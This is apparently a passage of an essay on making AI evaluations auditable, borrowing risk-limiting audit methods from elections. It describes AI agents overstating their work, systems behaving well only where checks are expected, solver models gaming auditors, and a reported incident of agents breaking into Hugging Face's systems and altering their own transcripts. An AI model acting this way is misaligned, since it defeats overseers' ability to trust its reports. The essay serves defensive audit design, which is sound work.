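| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary CPU cores and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The introduction to *Attestable Audits* gives the enclave-to-GPU ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the ratio between an ordinary CPU and a GPU. At the enclave's speed, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with 8 minutes on the GPU. The CPU setups also had to use a compressed version of the model, which helps explain their lower accuracy.

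Most of the overhead comes simply from running a model on CPUs. Some GPUs offer similar protection, and *Attestable Audits* estimated in 2025 that they could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. It also noted that the protection didn't yet extend across several GPUs, which large models need. An agent that uses tools on other machines poses another problem, because the hardware can attest only to what happens inside it.

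Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Some attacks infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, others interrupt the protected program at carefully chosen moments, and others give the processor false information about its memory layout. The hardware's signature covers the firmware and software image, so people who check it can reject versions with known flaws, but not versions with unreported ones. Some attacks require control of the server, which a developer testing its own model on its own machines would have. If an attacker extracted the signing key, they could sign results for runs that never took place.

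If the same test were run on hardware from two vendors, a forger would have to break both. But leaks would also be more likely, since breaking either one would expose the model and the test questions.

### Comparison with seals on ballot boxes

Election officials protect ballots in a similar way. They close each container with a numbered seal and keep a custody log that records the seal's number and everyone who handles the container. Before an audit, they check that the seal is intact and its number matches the log. Someone who controls both the container and the log can open the container, fit a new seal and log its number, much as someone who controls a whole hash chain can rebuild it. Observers who keep their own copy of the seal numbers make this harder, as outside timestamps and witnesses do for a hash chain.

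A hash is more informative than a physical seal because it depends on the contents. A broken seal on a ballot box shows that someone may have opened it, but not whether they changed a ballot, and someone might get into the box without disturbing the seal. If the hash of a run record no longer matches, the contents have changed. Evaluators can then restore the record if they have another copy with the right hash, which officials can't do for a hand-marked ballot because it has no second copy.

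The custody log has an advantage too, because it lists the people who handled the records. A mismatched hash shows only that a record has changed since the hash last matched, not who changed it or exactly when. Evaluators therefore still need a list of who had access to the records and when. They also have more reason than election officials to seal their records early, since a program can rewrite 10,000 files in seconds, while altering 10,000 paper ballots takes many hours in a room that others may enter.

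### False and incomplete records with valid seals

Hashes protect false records along with true ones, just as sealing a ballot box protects any false ballots already inside. So when Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a dishonest harness, the chain verified every false record. Nakrani assumes that the software records events honestly. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that combines signatures, outside timestamps, a Merkle tree and witnesses. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but a person who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

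A record with a valid seal can also be missing evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their aims, because their system can protect only the events that reach it. In ten test scenarios, Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that *NovaFabric* recorded every expected call to a model or tool but captured on average only 65% of the expected kinds of evidence, because it doesn't yet record the others.

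## Showing that no record is missing or added

Developers can mislead auditors without altering any record, by choosing which ones to hand over. Suppose a system does acceptable work on 85% of its attempts. Its developers run it once on each of 10,000 tasks, see about 1,500 failures, run those tasks again and keep only the second record for each. If the second attempts go as well as the first, about 9,775 of the 10,000 records will show acceptable work. Every record is true and has a valid seal, and an auditor who checked them all would confirm a claim that at least 9,000 are acceptable. But the system did acceptable work on only about 8,500 of the tasks on its first attempt.

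Seals on the submitted records can't show whether a record was left out. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of the log. The log and its signatures are identical in both histories, so an auditor who has nothing else can't tell whether the agent followed the rules. An outside record can reveal the omission. In Zhao's teaching example, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four.

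A single forbidden action refutes a claim that an agent always followed the rules. Zhao points out that to support the claim, auditors need a record that would have shown any violation. They also have to check each of the two records against the other to find both invented and missing runs, as Dai and colleagues did for the entries within a single run.

### Ballot accounting

Election officials guard against missing and extra ballots with a manifest, a document that gives the number of ballots and the location of each. In Rivest's example, a county has 200 boxes of 50 ballots and a last box of 17, for a total of 10,017. Each ballot has an address, such as the fifth from the top of box 43. Auditors draw a number from 1 to 10,017 and fetch the ballot at the corresponding address, so they can never draw a ballot that the manifest leaves out.

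Rivest advises officials not to derive the manifest from the equipment that produces the cast-vote records. If a faulty scanner skipped 300 ballots and officials took the manifest from its count, the manifest would match the cast-vote records and nobody would look for the missing ballots. Some scanners print an identification number on each ballot. Rivest would probably keep even those numbers out of the manifest, because they come from machines the audit is supposed to check.

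Officials test the manifest by ballot accounting, the part of the compliance audit in which they compare the number of ballots with a count from another source. According to Jorge Bañuelos and Philip Stark in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, the number of registered voters gives a loose upper limit on the number of ballots, and the number of signatures from people who came to vote gives a tighter one. If the manifest lists more ballots than the limit allows, someone may have stuffed the ballot box. Bañuelos and Stark offer no statistical remedy for that and recommend recounting the ballots and looking for fraud.

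In an AI evaluation, the harness is in the scanner's position. If it fails to save a run, its list of runs will probably omit that run too. A count from the evaluated system would be even less reliable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares AI agents' reports of their work with their session logs. Agents claimed to have "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests" when the logs showed a handful of changes.

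### How accurate the manifest must be

A fairly small error in a manifest can ruin an audit. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, show this with an election of 100 ballots in two batches. The first batch has 49 ballots, all for candidate A, and the second has 51, all for candidate B, so B has won by two points. If the manifest swaps the two batch sizes, auditors who follow it will draw from A's batch 51% of the time. Their sample will on average show A ahead by two points, and drawing more ballots would make them more confident in the wrong winner.

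A comparison audit can also fail. Suppose the manifest and the cast-vote records both omit four of B's ballots, so that A appears to have won by 49 to 47. Every remaining record matches its ballot, so the auditors find no errors. In general, errors in batch sizes can void the risk limit once they are about as large as the margin.

The safe solution is to count every ballot by hand, but Fuller and colleagues estimate that this would take nearly 14,000 hours for the 16 million ballots California cast in 2024. They propose a cheaper test:

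1. Officials estimate the size of each batch by weighing it or measuring the height of the stack. The estimates can be rough, as long as officials know how far off they might be.
2. They compare the estimates with the scanners' counts, and stop if any count is too far from its estimate.
3. They draw some batches at random, with larger batches more likely to come up, and count those by hand.
4. If every hand count is close enough to the scanner's count, they use the scanners' counts as the manifest. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

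A bad manifest could pass if the random draw missed the bad batches. Fuller and colleagues count the probability of this toward the risk limit. Auditors with a 5% limit might split it into 1% for accepting a bad manifest and 4% for missing wrong votes in the sample. They also reserve part of the margin for small manifest errors that the test tolerates. Auditors can calculate the chance of accepting a bad manifest, unlike the chance that someone has corrupted the records, because it comes from their own random draw.

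For a comparison audit in California with a 3% margin, officials would count about 21,000 ballots instead of all 16 million to check the manifest. The audit sample would grow from 263 ballots to 836. The whole job would take about 32 hours. With a full count, it would take roughly 438 times as long. These are estimates from a model that assumes, for example, that setting up and counting takes about three seconds per ballot.

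A program can count 10,000 files in seconds, so AI evaluators hardly need a shortcut for counting, but they lack an independent number to compare the count with.

### Counting what cannot be found as an error

Even with a good manifest, auditors will sometimes go to a box and find that the ballot isn't there. Bañuelos and Stark worked out what to do in that case. Their method needs only an upper limit on the number of ballots. Suppose auditors are sure that voters cast no more than 24,000 ballots, but the manifest lists only 22,371:

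1. The auditors draw a random number from 1 to 24,000.
2. If the number is above 22,371, no ballot on the manifest corresponds to it. The auditors pretend that they found a ballot, and that it was the worst one possible for the reported result. In a comparison audit, that means a vote for the loser that the machine had given to the winner.
3. If the number is 22,371 or lower, they look up the location. The number 17,256 might stand for the 142nd ballot in the 89th group.
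4. If that group turns out to hold only 140 ballots, they again pretend to have found the worst possible ballot.
5. If the ballot is there, they read it as usual. They then repeat the procedure until they have enough evidence or decide to count everything.

The method keeps the risk limit intact. If the ballots that the manifest overlooks were moved into the places where it lists a ballot that doesn't exist, every ballot would have the right chance of selection. When auditors draw one of those places, they count it in the way least favorable to the reported result, which can only make it harder for that result to pass. They don't have to know how many ballots are missing, or assume the worst about the ones they never draw. Adida and colleagues use the same rule for a voting system in which paper ballots travel by mail and may arrive late or never.

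In the evaluation with 10,000 sub-judgments, 401 wrong acceptances are enough to make the developers' claim false. Suppose the developers can't produce the run records for 300 of the accepted items. The worst possibility is that the judge was wrong about all 300. (Missing records for rejected items wouldn't matter, because the worst possibility there is that the judge was right.) The chance that 74 draws avoid every missing record is

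(1 − 0.03)^74 = 0.105.

So nearly nine times out of ten, the experts would draw at least one missing record, count it as a wrong acceptance and have to check everything. The claim would pass that check if they found at most 100 wrong acceptances among the other records.

The experts can avoid most of this work because a program can look for all 10,000 records before anyone draws a sample. They then count the 300 missing records as wrong acceptances. The claim can be false only if the judge also wrongly accepted at least 101 of the 9,700 items that still have records. If 287 draws from those 9,700 contain no error, the claim stands with a 5% risk limit. The experts would need about 72 hours to check the 287 draws.

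| Missing records | Chance that 74 draws from all 10,000 avoid them | Error-free draws needed from the remaining records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 74 |
| 100 | 48% | 98 |
| 200 | 22% | 145 |
| 300 | 10.5% | 287 |
| 400 | 4.9% | 28,758 |
| 401 | 4.8% | no number is enough |

With 401 missing records, the worst case already makes the claim false, so nothing in the other records can rescue it.

Finding the missing records first saves a great deal of work here. If the experts drew from all 10,000 items and came across the missing records by chance, they would have to plan for many apparent errors. For instance, they could make about 2,900 draws and tolerate up to 98 errors. The claim would then pass about nine times in ten if the judge had made no real mistakes. Fuller and colleagues also got better results in comparison audits when they subtracted possible missing ballots from the margin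 instead of leaving them in the draw. Bañuelos and Stark's version makes more sense for paper ballots, where checking every location first would mean handling every ballot.

Under either version, developers gain nothing by deleting the record of a failure, because a missing record counts as a failure anyway. But the auditors have to know that the record is missing. In the example with 1,500 repeated tasks, the developers would hand over a manifest with 10,000 entries and a record for every one.

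### Outside counts of AI runs

To detect the extra 1,500 runs, auditors need a count that doesn't come from the developers' list. Several parties may have one:

- The service that creates a sandbox for each run can keep a launch log. It records the start of a run before anyone knows the result, so whoever keeps it has no reason yet to leave the run out. It won't include runs that someone starts elsewhere.
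- The model's provider can count calls. The number of calls per run varies, though. In the study by Dai and colleagues, 28 runs took 268 calls with one harness and 316 with another. Auditors therefore can't work out the number of runs from a total, unless each call carries an identifier for its run.
- The provider's bill gives the total cost. Like weighing a stack of ballots, it can reveal that 1,500 runs are missing but not that one is.

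Suppose a launch log shows 10,200 starts for 10,000 tasks, and the developers can't explain the extra 200. *Doing More With Less* (2025) explains that election auditors can make unequal counts match by adding blank vote records, or by deleting records in a way that doesn't change the reported outcome. AI auditors could likewise add 200 blank entries and assume each stands for a failure that the developers replaced with a success. A claim about first attempts could then be false with as few as 201 wrong acceptances in the submitted records, so the experts would need 148 error-free draws instead of 74. With 1,500 unexplained starts, no sample could support the claim.

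Published research sometimes contains enough detail to attempt this kind of accounting. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that one experiment, on a simulated chemistry problem, used 419 sessions with a model and cost $54.27. Their design called for 2 sessions for the original result, 192 sessions for 96 attempts to match it, 45 control runs, and 180 runs that tested the effect of feedback. If each of those runs took one session, the total is 419. An auditor could ask the model's provider whether it billed for the same number.

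Auditors can also count runs in advance. Zhu and Chang (2026) tested this in *ClaimReceipt* on simulated sales between AI buyers and sellers. Before any model started work, they signed a list of 30 planned runs and issued a numbered ticket for each. Every ticket then had to lead to a final record. When they withheld the last record, the other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, but the verifier flagged coverage as unconfirmed and blocked even a purely descriptive report of the results. The tickets and records added only about 0.02% to the models' running time.

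Tickets can't reveal runs that never received one. Someone could run the whole experiment privately and request tickets only for a version that works. Zhu and Chang therefore state with every passing result that it covers only the runs that entered through the ticket system. In their test, one operator also held the keys for every role, so the tickets offered little protection against that operator. A developer that tests its own model on its own servers could have the same control. An auditor could issue the tickets instead and have an outside company host the sandboxes, but someone could still run the experiment privately first.

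Counts also help detect added records. Someone could copy the record of a good run and file it under the number of a failed one. Fuller and colleagues found a similar weakness when auditors pick a paper ballot at random and look up its cast-vote record by the number printed on it. If many ballots share a number, they all lead to the same record, and the machine can contain invented records that no ballot leads to, so the auditors must also check their sample for repeated numbers. For AI runs, a program can compare the hashes of all 10,000 records to find exact copies. A forger could defeat this check by changing a single character, but not if each run's ticket number also appears in a launch log that someone else keeps.

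Even honest outside logs may be incomplete. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the recipient of an AI agent's action signs a receipt and stores it in a log. An owner who requests all the receipts can verify each one that arrives, but can't tell whether any are missing. Among other solutions, the paper proposes sending every receipt to several independent logs and querying them all. A receipt would then be missing from the combined results only if every log omitted it.

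### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which a seller who can withhold information but can't lie about it ends up revealing everything. Suppose that developers know their system's true score, that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that anyone can verify a published score. If readers assumed that a silent developer had an average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only those with the lowest scores have nothing to gain from publishing. Readers can then treat silence as the worst possible score, much as Bañuelos and Stark assume the worst about a ballot that nobody can find.

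This works only if readers know that the developers have a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure stops short of the bottom when a silent party might simply have nothing to disclose. Let *p* be the probability that a developer has a score. Developers stay silent if their score is below a cut-off *x*, which equals the average score that readers expect of a silent developer. With evenly spread scores, the cut-off satisfies

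*px*²/200 + (1 − *p*)*x* = 50(1 − *p*).

If half of all developers have a score, those scoring below about 41 don't disclose it, and readers can't distinguish them from developers who never ran the test. If 90% have one, the cut-off falls to 24, and at 99% it is still 9. Bad results can therefore stay hidden even when readers are almost sure that a developer ran the test.

The same reasoning applies to single runs. If outsiders don't know how many times developers ran a task, they can't tell a withheld failure from a run that never took place. A launch log lets them tell the difference. The reasoning assumes that developers can't lie about what they disclose, which tamper-evident records help ensure. It also assumes that disclosure does developers little harm, but those with trade secrets in their logs may withhold them for reasons unrelated to failure. These developers could let an auditor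 confirm privately that the withheld records exist and what they contain.

A launch log leaves developers with one more excuse, which is that the run crashed before producing a usable record.

### Discarded runs, retries and crashes

Ning and colleagues' Discovery Certification Protocol, which has a strict rule about unfinished runs, tests whether an AI research agent's result depended on the experiments it ran. Fresh agents receive the same starting information but no new experimental results. If even one of them matches the original result, the claim that the result depended on the experiments fails. In several of their tests, none of 96 fresh agents succeeded, which gives 99% confidence that such an agent would succeed less than 4.7% of the time.

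A claimant might be tempted to delete the record of a fresh agent that succeeded. That would leave 95 failures, and the upper limit would still round to 4.7%, so the deletion wouldn't show in the statistics. The protocol therefore keeps every attempt in the ledger once it has started, including timeouts, invalid outputs and infrastructure failures. Ning and colleagues want an independent authority to fix the ledger in place before the test, and they expect the model provider's records to reveal any attempts that started but are missing from the ledger. They ran their own audits locally, without such an authority, and issued no formal certificates.

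Evaluators can keep every attempt without counting every attempt towards the result. They have good reasons to do trial runs, for instance to check that the tools work. The chemistry experiment had 419 sessions, or 435 including those run during development. An auditor who compared the 419 with the provider's bill would want to know what the other 16 were. Developers can answer that convincingly if they label trial runs before starting them, and preferably use a separate account for them, because labelling runs afterwards would let them pass off any failure as a trial.

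Retries need a similar rule. It can be reasonable to give a system three attempts at a task, as long as the claim says so and the record includes all three. Zhu and Chang tested their verifier with two versions of a retry. It accepted the one that kept the first attempt on record and rejected the one that hid the retry.

Crashes are harder to handle, because they may or may not be related to the evaluated system. A power failure before the system does anything is not evidence about its abilities, and the protocol allows evaluators to replace some runs that fail this early, under a rule they set beforehand. The original start remains in the ledger. But a system can also cause a crash, by filling up the disk or interfering with the harness. It might do so in exactly the runs that evaluators most want to see, and replacing those runs would remove the evidence.

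One solution is to score every crash after the system's first action against the developers' claim. A crash should count as a failure if they claim that their system is competent, and as a success if they claim that it can't carry out a dangerous task, because it might have been about to succeed. The protocol is less strict. It scores some timeouts and absent outputs as failures, even though a fresh agent's failure helps the claimant. If it scored them as successes, a single timeout among 96 attempts could defeat a sound claim. It relies on other safeguards, such as checking how often the fresh agents produce valid output and whether they can complete a control task.

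Evaluators are also likely to meet failures their rules didn't anticipate. In a test on data about dried beans, one of the 96 fresh agents created an extra file in a directory reserved for the evaluators' messages. Under the original rules, the audit was incomplete and the claim remained undecided. Ning and colleagues then changed the rule to treat the extra file as an ordinary error, and the claim passed. The change may well have been sensible, since the file contained only public material, but they made it after seeing the scores. They published both verdicts and labelled the second exploratory.

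## Fixing the records before the sample is drawn

Ning and colleagues disclosed that they had changed a rule after seeing the scores. Similarly, an audit sample is worth little if someone can alter records after learning which ones the experts will read, or pick the sample after learning which records are bad. To prevent both, evaluators first have to commit to every run record and sub-judgment by publishing a value, such as a Merkle root, that binds them to those records without revealing their contents. They choose the sample only after that, by a random process that nobody controls.

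A forger who knows the sample in advance needs to alter far fewer records. In the evaluation with 10,000 sub-judgments, a forger would have to hide 200 of the 600 wrong acceptances for the developers' claim to survive a full check. But a random sample of 74 contains only four or five of the 600 on average. If the forger knows which ones they are, altering just those records will prevent the full check from happening. With 2,000 wrong acceptances, the forger would need to alter about 15 records instead of 1,600.

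### Colorado's dice and Cuyahoga County's recount

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out a timetable that keeps these steps in order:

- At least 32 days before the election, the Secretary of State publishes the risk limit.
- By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, counties upload their manifests and cast-vote records, with a hash of each file.
- On the thirteenth day, randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at a public meeting. At least 20 rolls produce a number called the seed.
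- A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots, and the Secretary of State publishes the list before midnight.

Twenty digits allow 10²⁰ different seeds, so nobody can prepare for all of them. Anyone who has the seed and the manifests can run the program and confirm the list. KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026) reports that counties finished the audit before certifying the results of the November 2026 election, in which Colorado voters cast about 2.74 million ballots. Texas livestreamed its own selection by dice that month, according to Houston Public Media. In Pennsylvania, ten state employees rolled the dice, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

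Colorado's hashes commit the counties to the machines' readings of the ballots, but not to the paper ballots themselves, whose integrity still depends on seals and custody logs. AI evaluators can commit to both their scores and the run records behind them, because the run records are files too.

Cuyahoga County, Ohio, shows what can happen when insiders control the sample. In a recount, Ohio law required each county to count a random 3% of its ballots by hand (Salon, 2007). If that count and a second one both raised doubts about the machine tallies, the county had to count every ballot by hand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio poll workers convicted*, prosecutors said county workers spent three days behind closed doors before the public recount of the 2004 presidential election, picking ballots they knew would match the machine tallies. The sample matched, and The Vindicator's *Prosecutor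 claims recount rigged in Cuyahoga County* reports that this allowed the workers to recount the rest by machine.

Appel and Stark cite the county as one where officials altered precincts' tallies after learning that those precincts were in the sample. According to Election Law @ Moritz's *State v. Maiden* (2007), the criminal charge was instead for opening and counting ballots too early, which gave the workers the information they needed to make the check succeed. A jury convicted two of them in January 2007. That November, with another trial scheduled, they pleaded no contest. Turner (2007), in *Elections board workers take plea deal*, reports that they received probation without admitting wrongdoing.

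Publishing the tallies before the sample is drawn would prevent the cheating that Appel and Stark describe, but preventing what the prosecutors alleged requires a public random draw.

### The protocol for an AI evaluation

Evaluators could follow the same order:

1. Finish every run and every sub-judgment. Write down the claim, the number of draws, what counts as an error and what happens if the experts find one.
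2. Publish a Merkle root that covers this plan, the manifest, the run records and the verdicts. The plan has to name the future event that will supply the random number, such as a dice roll at a certain meeting, and a substitute in case the event fails.
3. Wait for the event.
4. Derive the sample. Join the random number to the number 1, hash the result, read the hash as a whole number, divide it by 10,000 and take the remainder. If the remainder is 7,310, the first draw is item 7,311, since remainders start at 0. Repeat with 2, 3 and so on up to 74.
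5. Open the selected records. The developers hand over each one with the few hashes that connect it to the root.
6. Have experts judge the records and apply the plan. A record that is missing or doesn't match the root counts as a wrong acceptance.

Adida and colleagues have election observers follow the same order, first seeing the manifest and the cast-vote records, then watching the seeding, then checking which ballots the program selected. The root commits the developers only to the records it covers, so evaluators still need an outside count to show that no run is missing.

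### A selection that anyone can recompute

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar check for a market in which people rent out their computers to run AI models. A computer's owner could save money by running a smaller model than the customer ordered. Checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it, so the market can check only a few answers.

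Before a job starts, the market's operator signs a description of it that names a future round of public randomness. The owner delivers the answer, both parties sign a receipt, and the receipt goes into a public log. The random value comes out only after the deadline for logging receipts. The market then audits the job if

int(H(label ‖ H(*R*) ‖ *ρ*)) / 2²⁵⁶ < *p*,

where *R* is the receipt, *ρ* is the random value, *p* is the published audit rate and the label is a fixed piece of text. The hash, read as a whole number, lies between 0 and 2²⁵⁶. Dividing it by 2²⁵⁶ gives a fraction between 0 and 1 that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. With an audit rate of 0.001, the market audits one job in a thousand on average.

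In the formula, the receipt gives every job its own fraction, and the random value stops the owner from calculating that fraction before delivering the answer. All the inputs are public, so anyone can recompute the selection for every logged receipt. This prevents the operator from secretly auditing fewer jobs or auditing only the owners it dislikes. A job with no receipt goes to a dispute process, so nobody can avoid an audit by losing the receipt.

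AI evaluators could use this formula instead of a fixed number of draws. If 401 wrong acceptances make the claim false, an audit rate of 0.745% has a (1 − 0.00745)^401 chance of missing them all, which is just under 5%. This rate would select 74 or 75 of the 10,000 items on average, and usually between about 57 and 92. Because evaluators would decide whether to audit each record separately, the formula also works when records keep arriving.

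Lin and Zhang aim to deter cheating. The market holds back a week of each owner's earnings and keeps them if it catches the owner cheating. An owner with 2,000 jobs a day would lose 14,000 payments, so if the check detects 90% of cheating, auditing one job in 12,600 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Auditing so rarely gives little evidence of how many answers were bad. An evaluated system has no earnings to lose, so evaluators can't rely on so few checks.

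### What a second draw costs

The 5% risk limit assumes a single draw. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of passing with any one seed, and the developers can try 20 seeds in private and publish the one they like best. The chance that at least one seed clears the claim is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

| Seeds tried | Chance that a false claim passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
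| 100 | 99.4% |

The further a claim is from the truth, the more seeds the developers have to try, but a program can test seeds very quickly. With 1,000 wrong acceptances, about one seed in 2,400 gives 74 draws without an error. With 2,000, about one in 15 million does, and an ordinary computer can still search that many. The developers must know which verdicts are wrong, but they could find out by having their own staff check the records beforehand, much as the workers in Cuyahoga County allegedly did with ballots.

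An organiser who dislikes a seed could excuse a redraw by saying that the video failed or that a die fell off the table. The plan therefore needs to specify a substitute event, and observers should treat any unplanned redraw as a failed audit. Officials can also gain an advantage by changing other parts of the plan. Appel and Stark want legislators to set the risk limit, because an official who chooses it may have a conflict of interest. Colorado's Secretary of State chooses it, within a maximum, and may also alter any of the audit's requirements by order.

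The seed has to include something that nobody knows until after the Merkle root is public. If the root alone were the seed, the developers could change the sample by adding a space to one record. They can't predict the root that a change will produce, but they could try thousands of changes before publishing a root, and keep the one that gives the most convenient sample.

### Partial checks of cryptographic proofs

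The order matters in the same way when auditors check only part of a cryptographic proof. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes how a company could prove that it ran the model it advertises without revealing the model's weights. The company commits to the output of each of the model's layers and supplies a separate proof for each. Checking every proof would expose any substitution, except with negligible probability, but Wang projects that this would take about six minutes for one pass through a small 12-layer model.

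An auditor can save time by checking a random half of the layers. If the company tampers with one layer every time, one audit has a 50% chance of catching it, and five independent audits have a 97% chance. But a company that knows which layers will be checked before it commits can tamper only with the others, and the audits will never catch it. Wang's guarantee therefore requires auditors to choose the layers after the company has committed to all of them.

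Wang also suggests checking the layers that most affect the model's output. In GPT-2, the top-ranked half of the layers accounts for 65% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54% for a random half. The company has the weights, so it could probably work out the same ranking and predict which layers will be checked. Wang recommends this method only for saving effort, and assumes that the auditor either keeps the selection secret or accepts that some tampering will go unnoticed.

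Wang proposes deriving the selection from the published commitments to remove the need for secrecy. For partial checks, this has the same weakness as using a Merkle root as the seed. Each commitment includes a random number that the company picks, so a dishonest company could try different numbers until the selection missed the layer it had tampered with. If auditors check half the layers, that would take about two tries. A public random value like the one Lin and Zhang use would prevent this.

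### Tests that the developers have already seen

A commitment made too late also fails to protect an audit. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined schemes in which a company commits to a secret model and proves that the model passes an auditor's test. The commitment stops the company from switching models afterwards, but in many of these schemes the company sees the test data before it commits.

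Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could exploit this by building false training data around the test and then training a model on it in the normal way. One such model was over 99% accurate on the auditor's data but under 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. Simple statistical tests for differences between the training data and the audit data didn't reveal the attack. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, three of them because they seemed to be designed for public test data. The cryptography in these schemes worked as intended, but it proved only how the model performed on data the company already had.

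They propose that auditors use data independent of both the model and its training data, and collect new data for later audits if the company learns much of the old set. Evaluators should therefore have the developers commit to the system before drawing the tasks, and commit to the records before drawing the audit sample. If the developers had the 10,000 tasks during training, the experts' sample can still support the claim that at least 9,000 of those records are acceptable, but not a claim about how the system would do on other tasks.

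### Systems that expect an audit

Appel and Stark warn that if an audit sample is predictable, hacked voting software can cheat in the precincts that won't be audited. Similarly, an evaluated AI system could behave well only on the tasks it predicts experts will check. If evaluators draw the sample after the last run, the system can't learn during the runs which tasks were chosen. It may still guess that a certain kind of task won't be checked and cheat on it, but a random draw is as likely to select those tasks as any others, and experts can then find the cheating if the records show it.

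Evaluators could still give the system a clue by auditing only some of their evaluations. For elections, Appel and Stark recommend choosing the contests to audit partly at random, so that any contest might be audited. Evaluators could likewise publish the roots of all their evaluations and then draw at random the ones to audit.

Random draws don't help if the system detects the evaluation and behaves well throughout. All 10,000 records would then accurately show good behaviour, and the audit would confirm it. To learn how the system behaves elsewhere, evaluators need records of its ordinary work. Lin and Zhang's formula suits this because it selects from real jobs after the customers have received their answers, so nothing about a job shows beforehand whether the market will audit it.

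### Items that a model has flagged

Evaluators often have a model choose which items experts should see. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a solver model that answers questions and an auditor model that decides which answers should be checked more thoroughly. They train both with rewards and penalties, and analyse the outcome as a game.

In the simplest version, the solver gains Ω from a bad answer that looks good, and being caught reduces its reward by *D* compared with giving a good answer. Good and bad answers earn the solver the same reward on average when the auditor checks a share Ω/*D* of the answers. With a gain of 1, that share is 25% for a penalty of 4 and 10% for a penalty of 10. At this balance point, the solver's rate of bad answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, so a heavier penalty reduces checking without reducing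 bad answers. The balance is also unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training. Their method reduced made-up answers on programming tasks by up to 52%.

An auditor like this can be very useful for training, but it doesn't give experts a random sample. The share of answers it passes on depends on its rewards and on how the solver is behaving at the time, and an error it never flags never reaches an expert. Suppose the auditor flags 500 of the 10,000 sub-judgments and experts find 100 wrong acceptances among them. The experts can't conclude that 20% of all the sub-judgments are wrong, because the auditor selected suspicious ones, or that the other 9,500 are fine, because they haven't checked those.

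They can combine the two methods by checking every flagged item and then drawing at random from the rest. Since the experts found 100 wrong acceptances among the flagged items, the claim is false only if the 9,500 unflagged items contain at least 301 more. If 94 random draws from those items turn up no errors, the claim stands with a 5% risk limit. If the experts had found no errors among the flagged items, 70 draws would be enough, only four fewer than the original 74. Reading the 500 flagged items takes 125 hours, so flagging is a poor way to save effort on this claim, but it is useful for finding errors to fix.

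The evaluators have to include the list of flagged items in the commitment. Otherwise, someone could wait for the draw and then add a problematic item to the list, where it would count as a known error instead of triggering a full check.

### Answers to follow-up questions

An expert who reads a puzzling record may want to ask the judge model why it accepted the work, or ask the evaluated system why it deleted a file. The model produces its answers after the draw, so they are not part of the committed records. The question also reveals that someone is checking this item, and the model can fit each answer to the questions asked so far.

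Colorado's auditors can't question voters. They interpret the marks on the paper ballot using a published guide, and if they can't agree on what the voter meant, they record the disagreement. AI auditors could adopt a similar rule. An answer could direct the expert to a passage in the committed records, but only the passage would count as evidence. If the expert couldn't settle the matter from the records, the item would count as a wrong acceptance.

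Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, offer a way to get more out of the answers. A person who controls the computer on which a model runs can save the model's state and restore it later. Their method uses this to check a long computation:

1. The model works out the result and a long list of the smaller answers behind it, but doesn't send the list.
2. The verifier saves the model's state.
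3. The verifier asks for one entry in the list, restores the saved state, and asks for another.
4. The verifier checks some of the smaller answers against their source, such as a database or a human judge. Other questions test whether the list leads to the claimed result.

After each restoration, the model has no memory of the earlier questions, so its answers can't depend on them. The effect is the same as if it had written down the whole list beforehand. Rewinding therefore replaces a cryptographic commitment, and it can be faster. When Guan and colleagues converted an existing proof system to use rewinding, it produced proofs about twice as fast.

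The method assumes the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small share of the smaller answers changed. A wrong result then requires many wrong answers, and a few random checks will probably find one, just as 74 draws will probably find one of 401 wrong acceptances. In one experiment, the verifier checked computations with up to 67 million smaller answers by looking up a median of about 76 of them, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. The developers' claim can tolerate far fewer errors than those computations could, so the same certainty about it would take 678 draws.

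The verifier also has to control the machine, and the model must have no storage that survives the rewinding. The first condition is not met if the model runs on its developer's servers, unless the developer hands over control or uses hardware that the verifier trusts, and the second is not met if an agent can leave notes on another computer. For a judge model that only read a text and returned a verdict, the state is little more than the text, the verdict and the model's settings, which the record should already contain. For an agent, evaluators would also have to save its files and running programs before the draw.

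An expert could use rewinding to put each follow-up question to a fresh copy of the judge and compare the answers. If the judge's reasons are made up during questioning, its answers may contradict each other. But every copy starts from the same state, so all of them may give the same false explanation. Guan and colleagues' verifier can detect false answers only because it can look some of them up, and an expert cannot look up why a model reached its verdict.

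## What investigators could learn from records an AI system had altered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents also altered parts of their own transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions. Three outside investigators had to use those transcripts to work out what the agents had done and why.

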